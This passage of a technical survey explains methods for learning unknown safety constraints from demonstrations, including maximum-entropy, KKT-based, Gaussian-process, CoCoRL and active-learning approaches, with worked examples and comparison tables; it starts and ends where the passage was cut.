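A 10% allowance removes 18% of the disc's area, a 50% allowance removes two thirds, and a 100% allowance removes all of it.

A percentage also gives a large allowance on a long task. Suppose a van takes 60 minutes over a trip that would take 55 without a detour. With $\delta=10\%$, the learner can conclude only that trips shorter than 54.5 minutes are unsafe, so the detour doesn't prove that the 55-minute route is unsafe. The learner also can't apply the 10% to a short segment by itself, because the driver may have used the whole trip's allowance there.

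In 2018, Chou and colleagues also proposed a less drastic alternative, which gives each cheaper trajectory $k$ a probability $p_k$ of being unsafe. Each grid cell then has a probability $O_i$ between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no label, and the program requires

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cells of }\xi_k}O_i\ \ge\ p_k.$$

The sum is the expected number of unsafe cells on the trajectory. An unsafe trajectory has at least one, so this number is at least $p_k$. Cells on a demonstration still get a probability of zero.

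They tested this in a driving simulator, where a person had to steer around a box and between some trees. For a demonstration with cost $c$, they set the probability that a trajectory with a lower cost $c'$ was unsafe to

$$p=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c'<0.9c,\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{c'-0.9c}{0.1c} & \text{if } 0.9c\le c'\le c.\end{cases}$$

If the demonstration had a cost of 20, for example, the rule always labeled a trajectory with a cost of 17 as unsafe, and labeled one with a cost of 19 as unsafe with 50% probability. The resulting map had the highest error of all Chou and colleagues' experiments. They had expected this because the rule can mislabel trajectories.

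The rule assumes that no driver is more than about 11% worse than the optimum, and the data do not test that assumption. The program also does not accumulate evidence across drivers, whereas a likelihood would multiply it. If ten drivers each pass up a shortcut through the same doubtful cell, and each shortcut has a 50% chance of being unsafe, the program requires only $O\ge0.5$, the same as for one driver.

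Later demonstrations can correct some of the errors. If one passes through a cell that the program had marked unsafe, Chou and colleagues discard the lower-cost trajectory that caused the mistake.

Chou and colleagues concede that a conservative estimate is difficult to guarantee with the relaxed KKT program that minimises the total error in the conditions, because there is no known general relation between how much a demonstration overspends and how badly it violates the KKT conditions. Suppose someone minimises $k(x-3)^2$ with no constraint and ends up with a cost that is 0.01 too high. The stationarity error is

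$$2\sqrt{0.01\,k},$$

which is 0.2 for $k=1$ and 2 for $k=100$. In contrast, someone who carries a tray around the longer side of a table by the best route on that side has no KKT error at all, however long the detour.

The guarantee fails in the one-variable problem, where the relaxed program wrongly forbids every value between the largest choice and the true limit. In the bar-serving test, the estimates from five imperfect human demonstrations still tended to be conservative, but this result comes from one task.

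### Demonstrators who break the rule

The basic methods in both families assume that no demonstration violates the constraint. Scobee and Sastry list this as a limitation of their algorithm. Even the relaxed KKT program still strictly requires primal feasibility, so it rejects any constraint that a demonstration violates. If ten people stop at a limit of 1 and an eleventh goes to 1.4, maximum likelihood and the relaxed KKT program both return a limit of 1.4.

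Suppose the van driver takes the ring road on 19 mornings and crosses the closed bridge on one. The greedy algorithm can no longer forbid the approach street, the bridge or the exit street. The remaining routes carry too little probability to pass the threshold, so the algorithm returns no constraint, even though its model with everything open predicts the ring road on only 11% of mornings.

The recordings still contain strong evidence of the closure. Suppose the model gave the driver a 5% chance each morning of crossing the bridge even if it were closed. The 20 mornings would then be about $10^{16}$ times as probable with the bridge closed as with it open. Scobee and Sastry suggest this kind of extension, which would let the learner consider constraints that demonstrators occasionally violate. But the learner would need a plausible violation rate. If the rate were too high, the learner could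 mistake a permitted but seldom used road for a forbidden one.

Another option is to learn a soft constraint, which itself allows occasional violations. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, the demonstrator solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr]+\frac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Bigr]\le\epsilon.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is a charge for undesirable behaviour, and $\epsilon$ is the *budget*. If each bridge crossing carries a charge of 1 and there is no discounting, a budget of 0.05 allows one crossing in 20 trips on average, so a single observed crossing is consistent with the constraint.

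An agent with such a budget can make up for a bad step by behaving well afterwards. The neural method of Anwar and colleagues does not allow this because it multiplies scores together. They list the restriction to hard constraints as a limitation.

Demonstrations alone cannot show whether a constraint is soft or is hard but sometimes broken. A driver who must never cross a bridge but lapses once in 20 trips produces the same data as a driver who is allowed to cross once in 20 trips. A robot that learned a hard constraint with lapses would stay off the bridge, while one that learned a soft constraint would be allowed to cross it on 5% of its trips. Someone who knows the rule's purpose has to choose between these models.

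*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) uses "soft constraint" in a different sense. Actions, grid cells and features carry costs of different sizes, which an agent can trade against reward. This report calls such costs penalties.

The neural methods learn from how often the expert does something, so a single demonstrated action does not strictly rule out a constraint. To test how well this protects them, Liu and colleagues inserted random actions while generating demonstrations for the simulated half-cheetah, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. As this share rose, the learned policies broke the limit more often and earned less permitted reward. The GAIL-style penalty and the plain classifier were the most vulnerable. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, although its performance dropped significantly at 80%.

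That robustness is relative, because the maximum-entropy policy already broke the limit in 40% of runs when it learned from clean demonstrations. Random violations may also be easier to handle than deliberate ones. People tend to break a speed limit where it saves them time, which is also where obeying it should provide evidence that the limit exists.

More recent work still assumes that the demonstrations satisfy the constraint, including the 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, which combines ideas from both families.

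### Errors in the recording

Suppose a perfect demonstrator always stops exactly at a limit of 1, but the sensor adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Maximum likelihood and the relaxed KKT program both return the largest recorded value as the limit. That estimate averages about 1.08 with 10 recordings, 1.13 with 100 and 1.16 with 1,000. More data make the estimate worse, and the error is dangerous because the learned limit allows values that violate the true one.

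Averaging the recordings would give the right answer here, but not if the sensor is perfect and the choices vary. With $\beta=1$ and the same limit, the average choice is 0.79 however many recordings there are, while the largest choice approaches 1 with more recordings. Choosing the right estimate therefore requires knowing whether the variation comes from the sensor or the choices.

Measurement errors are especially troublesome for the KKT conditions because complementary slackness depends on whether a trajectory touches a limit exactly. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that a recording with continuous random errors has zero probability of touching the limit exactly. If the recording falls just inside a known limit, that limit's multiplier must be zero, and the learner has to explain the behaviour without the limit.

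For example, suppose a learner knows that $x$ may not exceed 1 and must estimate the demonstrator's preferred value $m$, given a cost of $(x-m)^2$. The true $m$ is 3, so the demonstrator stops at 1, but the sensor records 0.98. The constraint appears inactive at 0.98, so its multiplier is zero and stationarity gives $m=0.98$, which is off by 2.02 even though the recording was off by only 0.02.

Researchers have developed three remedies, all of which learn costs and take the constraints as known. Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, combine the KKT conditions with maximum likelihood. They treat the recorded actions $u$ as an optimal plan $v$ plus normally distributed errors, and look for the cost weights $w$ and the plan that solve

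$$\max_{w,\,v}\ \ln p(u\mid v)\quad\text{such that } v \text{ satisfies the KKT conditions for } w.$$

The optimality conditions now apply to the planned trajectory instead of the recorded one, so the plan can lie exactly on a constraint boundary even if the recording does not.

The errors can represent sensor noise or clumsy execution of a good plan. A trajectory's probability depends on its distance from the plan, rather than on its reward as in the maximum-entropy model, so a deviation that leaves the reward unchanged is as probable as one that lowers it if the two are equally far from the plan.

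The method must also determine which limits the plan touches, and $n$ limits allow $2^n$ combinations. Menner and Zeilinger first fit a plan that touches none. For each limit, they calculate the highest likelihood that any plan touching it could have. If this is no higher than the likelihood of the first fit, they can ignore that limit. They rank the remaining combinations by a similar upper bound, try them in that order, and stop when none of those left could beat the best solution so far.

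For linear systems with a quadratic cost and no constraints, the method provably recovers the true weights on average if it also allows for errors in the recorded starting state. The relaxed KKT method does not recover them on average, because it tends to shrink the weights to make every stationarity error smaller.

In simulations of two small systems with a limit on the control input, all the methods were exact without noise. As the noise grew, the relaxed KKT method's error rose fastest. That method had the shortest run time, with a median of 0.15 seconds on the linear system. The likelihood method took 1.2 seconds, or 3.1 seconds when it also estimated the starting state.

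Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, approach the bias through a known problem in statistics. Ordinary regression allows for errors in the outcome but assumes exact measurements of the variables that explain it. Suppose an outcome rises by 2 for each unit of a variable whose variance is 1. If measurement errors with a variance of 0.25 affect that variable, ordinary regression gives a slope of

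$$2\times\frac{1}{1+0.25}=1.6,$$

even with unlimited data. The stationarity condition has the same problem because its coefficients are gradients at the measured states and actions. By accounting for these errors, the method's estimates converge to the true cost as the data grow. The guarantee covers linear systems with additive errors that average zero, constraints with flat faces and costs with quadratic terms.

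The 2025 constraint-relaxation method instead replaces each known limit $g\le0$ with a penalty $\rho\max(0,g)$. If $\rho$ is at least as large as the limit's Lagrange multiplier, a solution to the original problem also solves the new one. The penalty's slope jumps from zero to $\rho$ at the limit, so a small measurement error could still switch it on or off. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger therefore average the penalty over the possible errors, which gives a slope of

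$$\rho\times\Pr(\text{a noisy reading lies beyond the limit}).$$

A plan exactly on the limit is subject to half the full force, and a plan one standard deviation inside it is subject to 16%. The noise level determines how gradually the force changes, so nobody has to tune that rate.

They compared this method with the standard KKT method and with a simpler correction that treats readings beyond a limit as if they were on it. The table gives the average error in the learned cost weights, whose true values were between 3 and 10:

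| System | Noise | Standard KKT | Simple correction | Constraint relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Mass on a spring | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
| Simple car model | 5% | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Simple car model | 10% | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

The simple correction was slightly better for the mass on a spring but almost useless for the pendulum. It does not correct readings that fall inside a limit the true trajectory touched. The relaxation handles both kinds of error, and it remained accurate on the car model when the assumed car length was wrong by up to 5%.

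These results do not apply directly to learning constraints, because the relaxation depends on the distance between the recording and the limit, and the limit is still unknown when constraints are being learned.

### Random dynamics

The maximum-entropy formula gives each trajectory a probability that depends on its reward. This makes sense if the demonstrator chooses the whole trajectory, but when the dynamics are random, part of the trajectory depends on chance. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their formula holds exactly only for deterministic dynamics.

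Suppose the van can take a valley road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a hill road, which takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 40 if it is icy. Each condition is equally likely, so the hill road averages 25 minutes, and a sensible driver who cannot see the ice in advance takes the valley road. A simple extension of the formula multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its random events. With $\beta=0.5$, the two roads get the weights

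$$\text{hill: }\tfrac12e^{-5}+\tfrac12e^{-20}\approx0.00337,\qquad\text{valley: }e^{-10}\approx0.000045.$$

This gives the hill road a probability of 98.7%, as if the driver could choose whether it was clear. A learner that saw the driver always take the valley road would wrongly conclude that the hill road was closed.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replace the model with *maximum causal entropy*. It assumes as little as possible about each action, given only what the demonstrator has seen so far. The backward pass changes in one place, where an average over the possible next states $s'$ replaces the value of the single next state:

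$$V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{\beta R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_{t+1}(s')]}.$$

The hill road's weight, which depends on its average time, is now $e^{-12.5}$, and its probability falls to 7.6%. This is below the 9.5% cut-off for a stopping threshold of 0.1, so the learner leaves the hill road open.

To compare candidate constraints, McPherson and colleagues compute a ratio $F$, which replaces the surviving share of probability, $1-p$, in the deterministic algorithm:

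$$F_t(s)=\sum_{a\ \text{permitted}}\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\ln F_{t+1}(s')]}.$$

Adding a constraint multiplies each demonstration's likelihood by $1/F$ at the start state, so the best candidate has the smallest $F$. The algorithm computes $F$ for every candidate during the same backward pass as $V$, and computing time scales with problem size as it does in the deterministic version.

Random dynamics also change what a constraint can require. If a robot can slip in any direction, it may be unable to pass a forbidden cell without some risk of entering it. McPherson and colleagues therefore use *chance constraints*, which forbid any action whose probability of leading to state $x$ is above a tolerance $\psi(x)$. A tolerance of 0 allows no risk, and a tolerance of 1 removes the constraint.

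Lowering the tolerance can only raise the likelihood, as long as every demonstrated action remains permitted. The learner therefore sets $\psi(x)$ to the highest risk of entering $x$ that the demonstrator accepted, then raises it if necessary so that every neighbouring state has at least one permitted action.

This partly solves the problem of violations. An accidental slip into a forbidden cell does not rule out the constraint, because the method uses the risk of the action rather than its outcome. But one deliberate step into the cell would raise the tolerance to the probability that such a step succeeds.

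The test used a grid where each move went in a random wrong direction 10% of the time. Every state constraint tolerated up to a 25% chance of entering the restricted cell, so the agent could not aim for the cell but could pass it with a 1.4% risk of slipping in. The first five constraints the algorithm inferred from 100 simulated demonstrations were correct. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The improvement in likelihood had dropped off after the fourth constraint, so a stopping threshold might have excluded the sixth. Because the tolerance was the same everywhere, the test did not show how well the method can learn different attitudes to risk.

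Liu and colleagues tested the neural methods under random dynamics by adding normally distributed noise to the half-cheetah's movements. The methods generally still worked until the noise parameter reached about 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced violations for the maximum-entropy method and the plain classifier by leading them to learn stricter constraints. Stricter constraints are not necessarily more accurate, since they may also forbid safe behaviour.

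Bad luck can also cause errors in the optimality-based methods. If ice turns a 20-minute trip into a 30-minute one, the sampling method will treat a safe 25-minute alternative as a violation because it is faster than the demonstration. The ordinary KKT conditions don't fit this case either, because they describe a fixed plan and a driver on ice keeps adjusting the steering in response to what happens.

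Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025), in *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, apply the KKT conditions to the demonstrator's whole strategy, including these corrections. The demonstrator may see only part of the state, through noisy measurements $y$. The strategy consists of planned states $z$ and actions $v$, together with corrections when the measurements differ from the plan:

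$$u_t=v_t+\sum_{\tau\le t}K_{t,\tau}\,(y_\tau-C_\tau z_\tau).$$

The matrices $C_\tau$ give the measurements that the planned states would produce without noise, and the matrices $K_{t,\tau}$ set the strength of the corrections. The demonstrator chooses a strategy that satisfies the constraint under every disturbance within known bounds.

Such a demonstrator keeps a safety margin. Suppose the limit is 1 and disturbances can shift the position by up to 0.1 either way. The demonstrator aims for 0.9, and a learner that applied the ordinary KKT conditions to this plan would infer a limit of 0.9. The new method uses the worst case instead, which requires

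$$0.9+0.1-\theta\le0.$$

Since the demonstrator would have preferred a higher value, this condition must hold with equality, and $\theta=1$. If the demonstrator's corrections could halve the effect of the disturbances, the target would be 0.95 instead. The learner therefore has to recover the corrections as well as the plan. The demonstrations all share a strategy and starting state but have different disturbances, so the differences between them carry information about the corrections.

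Working with $K$ directly is difficult because its effects compound over time. Chiu and colleagues instead describe how later states and actions respond to each disturbance and measurement error. For linear dynamics, these responses satisfy linear equations, which makes the KKT conditions of the whole problem manageable. For nonlinear dynamics, they use a linear approximation and add a margin for its error.

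One method has been proven to recover the demonstrator's strategy accurately and to give a conservative estimate of the strategies that are safe under the worst disturbances. If errors corrupt the data during transmission, the error in the learned corrections grows in proportion. In simulations, the method recovered unknown constraints for linear systems and for nonlinear ones, including a quadrotor.

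The estimate depends on the assumed disturbance bounds. If the learner assumed disturbances of up to 0.2, it would infer a limit of 1.1, which is too permissive. The estimate is also too permissive if the demonstrator accepts some risk. Someone who tolerates an occasional overshoot might aim for 0.95, and a learner that assumed full protection against disturbances of 0.1 would place the limit at 1.05.

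## What must be known in advance, and how many demonstrations are needed?

The disturbance bounds are one of several things a learner may need to know before it sees any demonstrations. The four main methods differ in what else they require:

| | Tabular maximum entropy | Neural ICRL | Unsafe-trajectory sampling | KKT conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or cost | Exact, plus β | Exact, plus β | Exact | Known terms, whose weights may be uncertain |
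| Dynamics | A full model of every state and action | A simulator | Equations or a simulator | Equations with known slopes |
| Shape of the constraint | A list of candidate states, actions and features | None, but the user chooses the network's inputs | A grid, or a shape such as a union of boxes | A shape such as a union of boxes |
| Data beyond the demonstrations | None | Many practice runs, which may break the constraint | Simulated cheaper trajectories | None |

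Methods that use the KKT conditions need more than an ordinary simulator, because checking stationarity requires knowing how a small change in each action would alter the next state. Neural ICRL needs no equations, but its practice runs would be dangerous on a real robot. Offline versions learn from a fixed set of recordings, but the recordings still have to include behaviour that may be unsafe. For their 2026 tests on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues used an existing benchmark with 50,000 recorded steps from experts and 200,000 from weaker policies.

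The most common requirement is a known reward. Liu and colleagues note in their benchmark paper that ICRL methods generally assume one. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* still assumed a known reward in 2025, and its multi-task method needs a separate reward for each task.

### When the cost is uncertain

The KKT method can learn the cost and the constraint together if the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, $c=\sum_k\gamma_k c_k$. The gradient of each term along a recorded trajectory is known, so the stationarity condition stays linear in the unknown weights $\gamma_k$, and the same mixed-integer program can solve for them. The method classifies a state as safe or unsafe only if that classification holds for every permitted combination of weights.

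Suppose the demonstrator in the one-variable problem chooses $x=1$ at a cost of $\gamma(x-3)^2$, where the learner knows only that $\gamma$ is between 0.01 and 3. Stationarity gives

$$\lambda=2\gamma(3-x)=4\gamma,$$

which is positive for every permitted $\gamma$. The limit must therefore be exactly 1, even though the learner cannot tell how strongly the demonstrator wanted to exceed it. But if $\gamma$ could be zero, the demonstrator might be indifferent, and any limit of 1 or more would fit.

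This is also why Chou and colleagues could not learn anything about a box-shaped obstacle when two weights were uncertain, but had no such problem with twenty uncertain weights. The two weights could be negative, so the demonstrator might have preferred longer steps and made the same detours in an empty room. The twenty weights were always positive, so only an obstacle could explain the detours.

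A user can therefore leave the cost partly unspecified, as long as none of the costs they allow would explain the behaviour without the constraint. If the van driver might like the view from the ring road, the learner can include the view in the cost as a term with an uncertain weight. The ring road takes four minutes longer, so the detour proves that the direct route is closed if the view is worth at most three minutes to him, but not if it could be worth five.

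### Learning constraints without rewards

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which does not require the demonstrators' rewards to be known. It needs several demonstrators who obey the same constraints but may have different rewards, and it can learn soft constraints.

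The method describes each demonstrator's policy $\pi$ by a list $f(\pi)$ of expected feature totals, such as minutes of speeding. With discounting, later events count for less. Each unknown constraint $j$ is a linear limit on these totals:

$$\phi_j^\top f(\pi)\le\xi_j.$$

Suppose driver A averages ten minutes of speeding a week and never follows too closely, while driver B never speeds but averages four minutes of following too closely. Both obey every rule. A driver who averages five minutes of speeding and two of close following must obey every rule too, because

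$$\phi_j^\top\Bigl(\tfrac12f(\pi_A)+\tfrac12f(\pi_B)\Bigr)\le\tfrac12\xi_j+\tfrac12\xi_j=\xi_j.$$

The same argument applies to any weighted average of safe policies. CoCoRL therefore takes the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature totals as its safe set, then uses ordinary constrained reinforcement learning to find the best policy in that set for a new reward. The set is guaranteed to be safe if the demonstrations are safe, even if they are not optimal. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and constraints would make every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe.

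The hull's usefulness depends on the features. If there is one feature for visits to each state, a state that nobody visited has a total of zero for every demonstrator, and therefore for every average of them, so the learner forbids it. Broader features, such as speed and distance to other cars, let the learner generalise to new routes, but someone has to choose features that can express the real rules.

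The method also needs varied demonstrators, or the hull will be too small to contain a good policy for a new task. If rewards are linear in the features and every demonstration is optimal, the demonstrations will eventually reveal all the corners of the true safe set that matter. For a safe set with at most $v$ corners, the learner is sure to find the best policy for a new reward with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

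$$k\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/v)}{\ln(1-\delta/v)}$$

demonstrations. With 100 corners and $\delta=5\%$, that is about 15,200. The corresponding bound for noisily optimal demonstrators is about $2\times10^{18}$ with four features, $\beta=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, so it is no guide to practical data needs.

In a driving simulator, about 200 demonstrations were enough for good performance at a four-way intersection. The learned constraints remained safe when the experimenters trained on left and right turns and tested on driving straight ahead, and when they replaced defensive traffic with aggressive traffic. However, part of this safety came from a default controller that waited before the intersection and earned no reward. The car used it when the optimiser failed to find a policy inside the hull, which sometimes happened when the hull was small.

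Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with several forms of inverse reinforcement learning, which produced unsafe policies in both the driving simulator and 10-by-10 grid worlds. In the grid worlds, even a version that was given every demonstrator's reward and had to learn only a shared penalty produced unsafe policies. One reason is that some soft constraints have no equivalent penalty. For example, if a van may cross a bridge on 5% of its trips, a penalty that makes the crossing worthwhile on one trip makes it worthwhile on every identical trip.

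Demonstrators with different aims also cause trouble for the maximum-entropy approach, since one reward cannot describe them all. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, sort the demonstrators into a fixed number of types, $K$. Each type has its own weights on a shared list of features. Their method repeats three steps:

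1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type.
2. Update each type's weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type.
3. Forbid unvisited states one at a time, as long as each addition makes the whole set of demonstrations sufficiently more probable.

In a 6-by-6 grid, the learner received twenty unlabeled trajectories, ten from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. It recovered both preferences and correctly forbade the water that neither agent had entered. It also forbade some ordinary tiles that neither had visited.

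On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.027, against 0.25 for an earlier tabular method and 0.36 for neural ICRL. But sorting the demonstrators by type explains little of this advantage. In a separate test over 50 random sets of demonstrations from two types, the error averaged 0.023 when the method assumed two types and 0.027 when it assumed one. The larger gain probably came from estimating the reward instead of fixing it in advance. The user also has to supply $K$, which CoCoRL doesn't need because it doesn't infer each demonstrator's reward.

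### When the shape is unknown

An unknown shape is a problem for the KKT method because adding boxes makes the program much harder to solve. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) avoids choosing a shape by first extracting the information any constraint would have to match.

The earlier path over a peg had heights of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the slope of the cost at the three inner waypoints was 0, 4 and 0. To test whether the unknown constraint is active at a waypoint, the learner sets that constraint's multiplier there to zero and checks whether the known constraints can still balance the slope. They cannot balance the slope of 4 at the middle waypoint, so the unknown constraint must be active there.

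The learner then finds which way the constraint pushes. If $g\le0$ means safe, and the multiplier at the middle waypoint is set to 1, stationarity requires

$$4+\frac{\partial g}{\partial y}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\partial g}{\partial y}=-4.$$

The negative sign means the unsafe side is below. The size of the slope is arbitrary, because doubling $g$ and halving the multiplier would give the same force, but the boundary does not change. In more complicated systems, several directions may satisfy the conditions, for instance when a car is already braking before it reaches an obstacle. The learner discards such points.

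The remaining points provide places where $g=0$ and the direction of the boundary at each one. The method fits a *Gaussian process* to them. This is a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the value of $g$ at every state. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows further away. A learner can class a state as safe only when

$$\mu+\tau\sigma\le0,$$

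where a larger $\tau$ gives a wider safety margin. During training, an extra penalty discourages functions that would make demonstrated states unsafe.

Chou and colleagues compared this with a union of boxes and with a neural network trained on the same boundary points and directions. In each cell of the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of states falsely classed as safe, and the number after it is the percentage falsely classed as unsafe:

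| Unknown region | Gaussian process, τ = 0 | Gaussian process, τ = 2 | Boxes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a hollow cup | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0.0 |
| High ground, for a car | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0.0 |
| Two boxes, for a quadrotor | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 86.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.9 / 0.0 |
| Tree, for a quadrotor | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0.0 |
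| Obstacle for a three-jointed arm | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

The boxes were best only where the true region consisted of two boxes and the learner was given this information. Elsewhere, the Gaussian process was much less likely to class an unsafe state as safe. But with a margin of $\tau=2$, it wrongly forbade most of the map in three of the five tests, because its predictions were uncertain everywhere far from the demonstrations.

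The Gaussian process does not give the strict guarantee of the original KKT method. Its probabilities are reliable only if the true constraint resembles the smooth functions that are likely under its prior, and the sharp corners of the two boxes caused errors. It still needs a known cost and known dynamics.

For planning, Chou and colleagues calculate the probability that the whole path is safe, since small risks at individual states add up. If each of 20 states independently had a 99% chance of being safe, the path would have only an 82% chance. The Gaussian process accounts for the tendency of neighbouring states to be safe or unsafe together. When they required a probability of 90%, all the plans they show for the car and the tree satisfied the true constraint.

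### How many demonstrations?

The optimality-based methods can work with a few demonstrations because one contact with a constraint can fix a parameter exactly. In the KKT method's earlier arm and quadrotor tests, five demonstrations determined 15 parameters and six determined 23, so some demonstrations must have determined several. A demonstration that touches no unknown constraint shows only that the states it visits are safe.

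A small number is therefore enough only if the demonstrations are informative. Consider a six-dimensional box with 12 unknown faces, and suppose each randomly chosen demonstration touches any given face with a probability of 30%. The chance that $N$ demonstrations miss at least one face is at most

$$12\times0.7^N.$$

It takes 16 demonstrations to bring this below 5%. Someone who knew where the faces were could choose far fewer.

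Maximum-entropy methods learn from places the demonstrator avoided, so they need demonstrations that cover the places the demonstrator was free to visit. Otherwise they infer constraints where data is only missing. In the 5-by-5 grid tests by Shah and colleagues, the share of safe states wrongly forbidden was highest with a single demonstration, then fell and levelled off as more were added. With 20 demonstrations on a 10-by-10 grid, the share was slightly higher than with 20 on the smaller grid because the trajectories covered less of the larger one.

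The sizes of published data sets can exaggerate the difference in how much data the two approaches need. Zhang and colleagues used a single expert trajectory per task when they applied the KKT conditions to learned dynamics, while the offline ICRL benchmark has 250,000 steps. But Zhang and colleagues only had to estimate one number in a constraint whose form they already knew, whereas the ICRL methods had to learn a neural network that could represent almost any constraint.

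A ball-shaped obstacle shows how much a known shape is worth. Suppose the learner knows two points $p_1$ and $p_2$ on its surface and the outward directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ there, each with length 1. The radius is

$$r=\frac{\lVert p_1-p_2\rVert}{\lVert n_1-n_2\rVert},$$

and the centre is $p_1-rn_1$. Two contacts are enough in any number of dimensions. If the learner does not know that the obstacle is a ball, it needs contacts all over the surface. At a spacing of half the radius, this takes about 13 points for a disc, 50 for a three-dimensional ball and 1,000 for a six-dimensional one. One trajectory can supply several of these points, but the total still grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

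### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner that can request demonstrations can choose ones that resolve its uncertainty about the constraints. If the van learner's demonstrations don't show whether the approach street or the bridge is closed, it can request a delivery to an address on the approach street. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) automates this choice for continuous constraints.

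GP-ACL fits a Gaussian process to the existing demonstrations and draws several possible constraint functions from it. For each one, it finds the point on the proposed boundary where the Gaussian process is most uncertain, and chooses a start and a goal for which the shortest safe path should touch that point. If the obstacle bulges outwards there, the start and goal should lie on either side of the bulge. If the boundary curves inwards, they should lie along a line that crosses the boundary. Since it is unknown which case applies, GP-ACL requests a demonstration for each.

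Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They ran three iterations and measured the share of test states that each method classified correctly:

| Simulated system and constraint | Active selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
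| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadcopter, active selection reduced the error from 5.8% to 0.8%. The advantage was smaller in some simpler tests. For example, for a point with momentum in a plane, accuracy on a rectangular obstacle was 97.62% with active selection and 96.92% without it. Active selection also led to fewer errors than random selection with a real seven-jointed arm, but Qiu and colleagues gave no accuracy figure because the seven-dimensional space is hard to sample adequately.

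Random selection is a weak baseline, since a person who understood the task might choose better starts and goals. The method can also request an unsafe start or goal, because it requires only a 55% probability of safety under the Gaussian process for most endpoints, and only 30% for one type. Someone who knows the constraint would need to reject such requests.

### Computing time

The cost of the KKT program depends on the number of demonstrated states and the complexity of the constraint. In the exact version for boxes, each face needs four switches at every demonstrated state. One three-dimensional box has six faces, so five demonstrations of 30 states each require

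$$4\times6\times5\times30=3{,}600\ \text{switches}.$$

A second box adds another 3,600. Solvers can often rule out most combinations quickly, but in the worst case each additional switch doubles the number they must check. The arm and quadrotor programs took less than 20 seconds. But in the Gaussian-process tests, Chou and colleagues stopped the car program after 60 minutes with 20 boxes, and the tree program after two hours with six.

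Using the learned constraint can take longer than learning it. For the arm, checking one state takes about 16 seconds, so checking 10,000 states one after another would take almost two days. The method therefore extracts whole guaranteed regions, which a planner can check quickly. Simpler constraints, such as the elliptical cylinder, are much faster to check.

The Gaussian-process method replaces the large integer program with small problems, all of which Chou and colleagues solved within half a second. Training the Gaussian process takes additional time, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it scales poorly with the amount of data. The standard exact calculation takes about eight times as long when the data doubles. Planning with the learned constraint took an average of three minutes for the car and 90 seconds for the tree.

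The running time of maximum-entropy methods depends less on the number of demonstrations, because most of it is spent predicting what an agent would do under each proposed constraint. For the tabular version, the time grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task. Shah and colleagues' version took about 0.3 seconds on a 5-by-5 grid and 1.6 seconds on a 10-by-10 grid with short trajectories, and 0.4 and 4.7 seconds with longer ones. A table soon becomes too large for a robot, since dividing each of the half-cheetah's 18 state variables into ten intervals would give $10^{18}$ states.

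Neural ICRL doesn't need the table, but it has to keep training its policy as the constraint changes. In Shah and colleagues' comparison on the 5-by-5 grid, it took 8.9 seconds, while the earlier tabular method took 0.29 seconds and their own took 0.69. A neural network is therefore a poor choice for a problem small enough to list in full. Once trained, though, it can classify thousands of states in less time than the integer program for the arm needed to classify one.

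## What do direct comparisons show, and can the approaches be combined?

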